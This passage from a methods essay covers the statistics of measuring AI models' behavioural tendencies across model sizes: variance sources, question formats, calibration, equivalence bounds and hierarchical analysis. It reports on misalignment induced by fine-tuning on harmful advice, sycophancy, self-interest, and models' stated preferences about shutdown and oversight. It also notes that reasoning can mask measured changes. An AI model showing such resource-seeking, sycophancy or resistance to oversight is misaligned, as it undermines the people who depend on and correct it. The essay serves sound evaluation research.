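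Comparing models from one family removes many of these differences, but not always all. For example, a developer may train the smaller models on less text, or on answers written by the larger ones. Families also rarely have more than a handful of sizes. Pooling families gives more models, but differences between developers can then look like effects of size. In the invented example below, the smaller models come from the first family and the larger ones from the second.

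| Parameters | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 60% | – |
| 4 billion | 57% | – |
| 16 billion | 54% | 75% |
| 64 billion | – | 72% |
| 256 billion | – | 69% |

The score falls by 3 points per step within both families. A single line fitted to all six models rises by 3.3 points per step, because the second developer's models have higher scores at every size. Evaluators can avoid this error by fitting a separate starting level for each family and a common slope, which here gives the correct slope of −3. Each extra starting level uses up an observation, so these six models leave three degrees of freedom, the same as five models from one family. A family with only one model adds nothing to the estimate of the slope.

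Model families may not even share a common slope. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) gave models nine algebra questions with the same answer, one with a different answer, and then a final question whose answer matched the first nine. Some models copied the most recent answer. Performance fell with size in GPT-3, Google DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's models, but rose in Google's PaLM. An average over these families would describe none of them well. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that plotting performance against training compute can mislead, because families divide compute differently between model size and amount of text.

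Schreiber and Goldstein pooled GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and found a correlation of 0.67 between misalignment and size (p = 0.012). The study used over a million answers, but the correlation is based on 13 models. These models aren't all independent, because some are base and post-trained versions of the same model. Even if they were independent, the correlation's 95% interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.89.

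The correlation also depends mainly on the models above 200 billion parameters. The two largest are DeepSeek models. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so the study uses an outside estimate of 200 billion. Several of the large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The study counts all their parameters, and counting only the active ones would move these models on the chart. One smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the opposite effect.

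Some other results support the trend. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation with size was 0.90. This repeats the finding with different training data, though not with an independent set of models. They also cite a comparison within the Qwen3 family, in which medical data produced misalignment in about 42% of answers at 32 billion parameters and 0–9% at 8 billion. But they cite another study, of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, though not significantly (p = 0.07). Overall, this is fair evidence that some very large models are more susceptible, but much weaker evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters.

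### Trends that reversed

People often most want to know about the next, larger model. The line through the five invented scores predicts 72% for a model of about 1 trillion parameters. Even if the trend continues in a straight line, the 95% prediction interval for that model runs from 49% to 94%.

Real trends have not always continued. In 2022 McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They required at least 300 items per task and received 99 submissions. Entrants could see results for GPT-3 and might have picked tasks that suited its quirks, so the organisers also tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Eleven tasks won prizes, and most of their trends appeared in the majority of model families. In one task, models had to choose the word that completes a sentence such as "A beagle is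 not a type of ___". Small models performed at about chance, while many larger ones chose "dog", as if the "not" were missing.

Soon afterwards, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four PaLM models on the same 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as model size increased, and on the algebra task it rose throughout. The contest's precautions had made it unlikely that the original trends were peculiar to one model family, but its results could not show how performance would change beyond the largest model tested.

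Four models from one family are not many for establishing a U shape either. Four scores in random order fall and then rise a quarter of the time, so chance alone would produce about three U shapes among 11 tasks. The six observed are more than that, but some of them could be accidental. On several of these tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. GPT-4, which McKenzie and colleagues tested on five of the tasks, did well on some and poorly on others.

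Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and the largest do the intended one. A propensity could change with size in a similar way. For example, a model might first learn to recognise what the user believes and agree with it, and only at a larger size learn when agreement is inappropriate. Wei and colleagues did not test their explanation, and Zhao and colleagues found another possible cause. On their counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as they widened the models because the chance of a successful run fell and then rose, while accuracy within the successful runs kept improving.

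TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is a precedent closer to propensities. It first attracted attention because larger models repeated more of the falsehoods, but Wei and colleagues cite it as another case in which performance later improved with size. On the contest's task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, by contrast, performance first improved with size and then got worse.

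Irregular trends are common on capability tests. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. Performance on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped, was too noisy to read or showed no trend. Trends also depended on the setup. One test of common sense changed direction in one study but followed a clean line in another, which used some of the same training texts but differed in details such as the number of answer options. Another test seemed to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Berti and colleagues describe cases in which performance on easy and hard questions changes direction at different model sizes and the two patterns cancel out.

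## How large and varied must an evaluation be?

No number of items can by itself make a trend across model sizes trustworthy, because the wording and the training runs add errors that more items cannot reduce. To plan a study, evaluators need to know roughly how large each error is and which design changes would reduce it.

### A formula for the error of a slope

Suppose scores really do follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The training run, the wording and the choice of items can still move one model's score off the line. Together these errors have a variance of

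V = R + D/w + I/n.

R is the variance between training runs of the same size. D is the variance of the shift that one wording causes in one model but not in others, and w is the number of wordings. I is the variance of a model's result on one item, and n is the number of independent stems. The variance of the slope is then

V / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x is a model's place on the size scale. The formula leaves out shifts that affect every model equally, because they raise or lower the whole line without tilting it. Messing's formula for the error of a single score has a similar structure, with further terms for judges and repeated answers.

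In the invented example, the five models scatter around their line with a variance of about 24 squared points. The choice of 200 independent items accounts for about 12 of those squared points. We can't tell from the data how the other 12 divide between wording and training run, so we assume 6 each. The values of x run from 0 to 4, so Σ(x − x̄)² is 10.

| Design | Items | Wording | Run | Σ(x − x̄)² | Standard error of the slope |
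|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As run: 200 items, one wording, five sizes | 12 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 2,000 items | 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 1.15 |
| 2,000 items, ten wordings | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 2,000 items, ten wordings, nine sizes | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6 | 15 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited items, one wording, five sizes | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 1.10 |

Using ten times as many items reduces the standard error by only about a quarter. Evaluators can use all ten wordings without collecting extra answers by asking each item once, in one of the wordings, as long as every model gets each item in the same wording.

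The nine sizes cover the same range as the original five, with a new model halfway between each pair of neighbours. They also give a better estimate of the scatter, which lowers the threshold for significance from 3.18 standard errors to 2.36. Together, the changes reduce the smallest slope the study would detect 80% of the time from about 6 points per fourfold increase in size to a little over 2.

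A narrower range of model sizes also increases the standard error. If each original model were only twice the size of the previous one, Σ(x − x̄)² would fall from 10 to 2.5 and the standard error would double to 3.1.

### How the answer depends on the assumptions

The equal split between wording and run was a guess, so the next table starts from the same total of 24 and divides it in other ways. The columns add the same improvements one after another.

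| Items / wording / run | As run | 2,000 items | And ten wordings | And nine sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 6 / 6 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 12 / 0 / 12 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| 12 / 12 / 0 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 6 / 9 / 9 | 1.55 | 1.36 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| 24 / 0 / 0 | 1.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The second row uses a run variance close to the one in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, and extra wordings don't help there. The fourth row applies if half of the item error is common to all the models and so cancels out of the slope. The last row could arise if the items shared stems and the resulting correlation doubled the item error. Evaluators would then need little besides new stems.

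The total variance is also uncertain. With three degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for its true value is about 8 to 330, so the five scores are a poor basis for planning the next study. Evaluators can get better estimates from a pilot study that gives every model a few dozen items in several wordings. To estimate the variance between training runs, they need to train models repeatedly at one or two small sizes or use published figures from similar models.

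Pilot studies can lead to very different designs. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error on a safety benchmark by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating every call eight times would have cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, which had no judge, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance and differences between prompts for under 3%.

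That low share for prompts depended on which prompts counted as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies to it were cut off. Including it and marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

### Changing the whole question format

Rewording an item changes it less than asking about the same preference in a different format. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested eight models on 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing human oversight, in five formats. One was a forced choice between two outcomes. In two others, the model was told to collect points, and the penalty attached to one option rose until the model stopped. In the fourth, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes, and in the fifth, it predicted its own choice. Each format produced a ranking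 of the outcomes for each model.

Hung found that 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's ranking from another's changed with the format. Some of this could have been noise, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the format made no difference. The share averaged 27.8% in those simulations and never exceeded 44.2%.

Hung then calculated what share of the variance in a model's ranking would reappear with a new set of formats.

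| Formats | Repeats of each question | Share that would reappear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 5 (the actual study) | 35% |
| 5 | 10 | 38% |
| 10 | 5 | 52% |
| about 38 | 5 | 80% |

Doubling the formats helped far more than doubling the repeats, but the figure of 38 is only a rough projection. The forced choice and the predicted choice gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.99), and the two cost formats also agreed closely (0.86), so the five formats amounted to about three. The main analysis covered only five models because three others, including Claude, gave too few usable answers. Results also varied widely between outcomes, which the average doesn't show. Models' attitudes to human oversight were fairly consistent across formats, but the models could not be reliably distinguished on the deletion of their weights.

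Format can also change which model looks best. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same sycophancy items with lettered options and as open questions. The models resisted the user's opinion 19.6 percentage points more often on the open questions. GPT-5.2 scored best in the lettered version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open one. A program scored the lettered answers and a judge scored the open ones, so the gap reflects both the question format and the scoring method. An evaluator who used only one format could have ranked the models differently from one who used the other, and adding items would not have revealed the problem.

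### Calibrating an evaluation

A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and by weighing an object of known mass. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the equivalent of both checks to a propensity evaluation to find how small a change it could detect in a model after fine-tuning. A study of model sizes also needs to know how small a difference its evaluation can detect.

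Kaplan wrote 30 stems about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight. Another model paraphrased each stem six times, giving 180 items per topic. A third set contained 35 harmful requests, each in a single wording. A judge marked an answer as aligned if the model declined resources or influence that its task did not require, accepted oversight, or refused the harmful request.

Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Kaplan then compared each model with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effects of harmful content from those of fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless.

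A null test compares two measurements that should be equal. Each version of each model answered every item twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, as many as expected by chance.

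A positive control tests whether an evaluation detects an effect known to be present. Fine-tuning Qwen on entirely harmful advice lowered its share of aligned self-interest answers from 96.6% to 84.5%, and the interval for the change clearly excluded zero. Kaplan had chosen self-interest partly because an earlier trial with seven topics suggested a fall of about 18 points, so the main study used new stems to avoid counting the same lucky result twice. The average over all seven topics in the trial fell by only 2.6 points, well within its margin of error, so a single overall score would have missed the change.

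The next table gives the smallest change, in percentage points, that the evaluation would detect 80% of the time, for comparisons where Kaplan found little or no change.

| Model | Self-interest, 30 stems | Accepting oversight, 30 stems | Harmful requests, 35 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with reasoning | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, without reasoning | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
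| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

On self-interest, 30 stems were enough to detect changes of about 3 to 11 points. To detect 5 points in the noisier models, evaluators would need about 50 to 140 stems, which is 30 multiplied by (6.5/5)² in the best case and (10.8/5)² in the worst. The set of harmful requests was much less sensitive because each request came in one wording and contributed only two answers, compared with 12 per stem in the other sets. On self-interest, correlation within stems multiplied the variance of the comparisons by up to three.

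The judge accounted for only 2–16% of the noise, so Kaplan concludes that adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge. Messing found that judges caused most of the variance in a safety benchmark, but measured how far different judges disagreed, whereas Kaplan measured how often one judge changed its label on a second reading. Much of a judge's bias should cancel out in a comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning, but it may not in a comparison of a small model with a large one.

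### When reasoning hides a change

Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned Qwen models with reasoning on and off. The table shows the change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, with reasoning | Qwen, without reasoning | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
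| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the harmful training seemed to have little effect on Qwen until 90% of the data was harmful. With reasoning off, the effect was large and grew steadily. A measure of the model's internal activity also moved steadily, reaching 71% of its full shift when 75% of the data was harmful.

A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75% share, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with up to 256 tokens of reasoning. Less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so as far as Kaplan could tell, the model was not planning misconduct and then covering it up. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training a chance to take effect.

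Reasoning also brought nearly all the answers close to the top of the scale. This ceiling effect made the evaluation look most precise in this setting. A small detectable difference therefore does not by itself show that an evaluation is sensitive to the underlying tendency.

A chart of scores by model size can mislead if the larger models reason and the smaller ones don't, or if they reason for different lengths of time. The larger models could look safer even if all the models had the same tendencies. Evaluators can avoid this by testing each model with and without reasoning where possible, and plotting the two sets of scores separately.

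### What a result of "no change" means

A change that is not statistically significant may still be large. An equivalence bound measures how large a change could be and still be consistent with the data. It is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Researchers use a 90% interval because they test the upper and lower limits separately, each at the 5% level.

With reasoning on and a harmful share of 75%, Qwen's change had an equivalence bound of 2.9 points. With reasoning off and a harmful share of 25%, the change of −4.7 points was not significant, but its bound was 9.2 points, so it would have been wrong to report that the model had not changed. The steady decline at higher shares suggests that it had.

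A change can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Gringras compared models answering directly with models working inside several kinds of agent software, using 60,112 scored responses. One kind, called ReAct, lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for a negligible effect. But a small average can hide larger effects in individual models. With another kind of agent software, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

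Kaplan's equivalence bounds have weaknesses. Kaplan did not fix the reference margin of 5 points before taking the measurements. Readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and the comparisons with reasoning turned on used different servers, so their bounds are too narrow. Most of the harmful shares had only one training run, although where Kaplan did a second run, it agreed with the first within their intervals.

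The study also covers only two small models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and only changes that Kaplan caused deliberately. The items were easy to recognise as tests, and Kaplan did not test a model that deliberately hides its tendencies. The study can't establish how many stems a comparison of much larger models would need. Evaluators would have to repeat the calibration at both ends of their size range, because an evaluation that is more sensitive in large models could produce a trend with size even if the models' tendencies were the same.

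### Hierarchical models

The variance formula works for a balanced design, in which every model answers every item. Real data are often patchier. A hierarchical model estimates all the sources of variation together, from individual answers. For a size trend it could take the form

log-odds of the target answer = a + b × size + run + stem + wording + (wording × model),

where b is the slope. The last four terms are random shifts, and the analysis estimates how widely each varies.

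*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) provides software for statistical models of this kind, and Järviniemi and colleagues used it in their study of 23 language models. The main advantage is partial pooling, in which each group's estimate also draws on data from the other groups. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of 20 runs of one scenario, while the average over similar scenarios is 20%. If true rates vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance between scenarios is 100 squared points, and the sampling variance of 20 runs at a rate of 20% is 80. The estimate for this scenario is then 100/(100 + 80), or 56%, of the way from the average to the observed rate, which is about 31%. If the 40% came from 200 runs, the estimate would be about 39%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

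*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from resampling whole clusters. NIST found that well-specified hierarchical models gave scores similar to those from simpler methods and estimated uncertainty more efficiently. Hierarchical models rely on more assumptions, but analysts can check some of these against the data.

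A statistical model of a trend across model sizes must include a term for the training run, or the interval for the slope will be much too narrow. Even with this term, five scores contain little information about how much runs vary, so the result will depend heavily on the range of variation the analyst considered plausible beforehand. Analysts should report how the slope changes under other reasonable ranges.

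### If the budget is small

Few people can afford an evaluation this large and varied. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single agent task can easily cost hundreds of dollars in model use. Training another large model costs far more.

Some improvements require little extra work, however. Under the first set of assumptions, testing nine model sizes on 200 items each, spread over ten wordings, gives a slope with a standard error of 1.11. That takes 1,800 answers and is about as precise as testing five sizes on an unlimited number of items in one wording. If no family has nine sizes, evaluators can add a second family. Two families of five sizes, with 2,000 items in ten wordings and a separate starting level for each family, would give a standard error of 0.62, provided the families share the same slope.

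A small study can still make useful claims. One confirmed case shows that a model can behave a certain way in a given scenario. If the behaviour occurs in one of 20 independent runs, the 95% interval for its rate is about 1% to 24%, which may justify a safeguard or a larger study. A few dozen stems can detect a difference of 20 or 30 points between two particular models. With three or four models, though, researchers should publish the individual scores and describe any pattern as a hypothesis. Arawjo's software similarly reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

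### Checking a reported trend

The order of these checks matters, because a narrow margin of error is no use if the scores mostly reflect the answer letters.

1. Check that every item appears with its options in each order, or in a balanced set of orders, and that the study reports flip rates for each model. If the flip rate falls as size increases, letter or order bias may explain the trend.

2. Look for several wordings and compare their slopes. The average slope means little if half the wordings point the other way. Where possible, the study should include a second question format as well.

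3. Compare two scores from the same answers, such as the share of target answers and the average log-odds. If a judge did the scoring, try another judge or scoring rule. When Gringras replaced the judge with a search for typical refusal phrases, four of five exploratory findings would have come out differently, and some would have reversed.

4. Run a null test on the trend itself by shuffling the scores among the sizes. The five invented scores can come in 120 orders, and 12 of these give a slope at least as steep as the observed one, upwards or downwards. Chance alone would therefore produce such a slope 10% of the time.

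5. Look for a positive control in both small and large models. For example, researchers could fine-tune the smallest and largest models to show more of the behaviour and check that the evaluation detects it in both. A control task without the propensity is also useful, because a similar trend there would point to a general change in how models handle the test.

6. If the study reports no trend, ask for the equivalence bound. Suppose the five invented models had a slope of only 0.5 points, with the same standard error of 1.55. The 90% interval would still allow a rise of about 17 points from the smallest model to the largest.

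7. Check whether the researchers fixed the models, items, score and analysis before seeing the results. Gringras registered the main plan publicly and listed 29 choices that could affect the outcome. The registration also made mistakes visible. The original sycophancy items turned out not to test sycophancy, so Gringras replaced them, reported the change and kept the old items as a control.

8. Look for the individual answers. Chandrahas had only overall accuracies for the nine models on MMLU, so some gaps that seemed insignificant might have been significant in a paired test. For a size trend, each row of the data should give the model, the stem, the wording, the order of the options, the answer and its score, along with the judge and the reasoning setting. Järviniemi and colleagues published their code and transcripts, which allow others to repeat the analysis with a different score or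 leave out a doubtful scenario.
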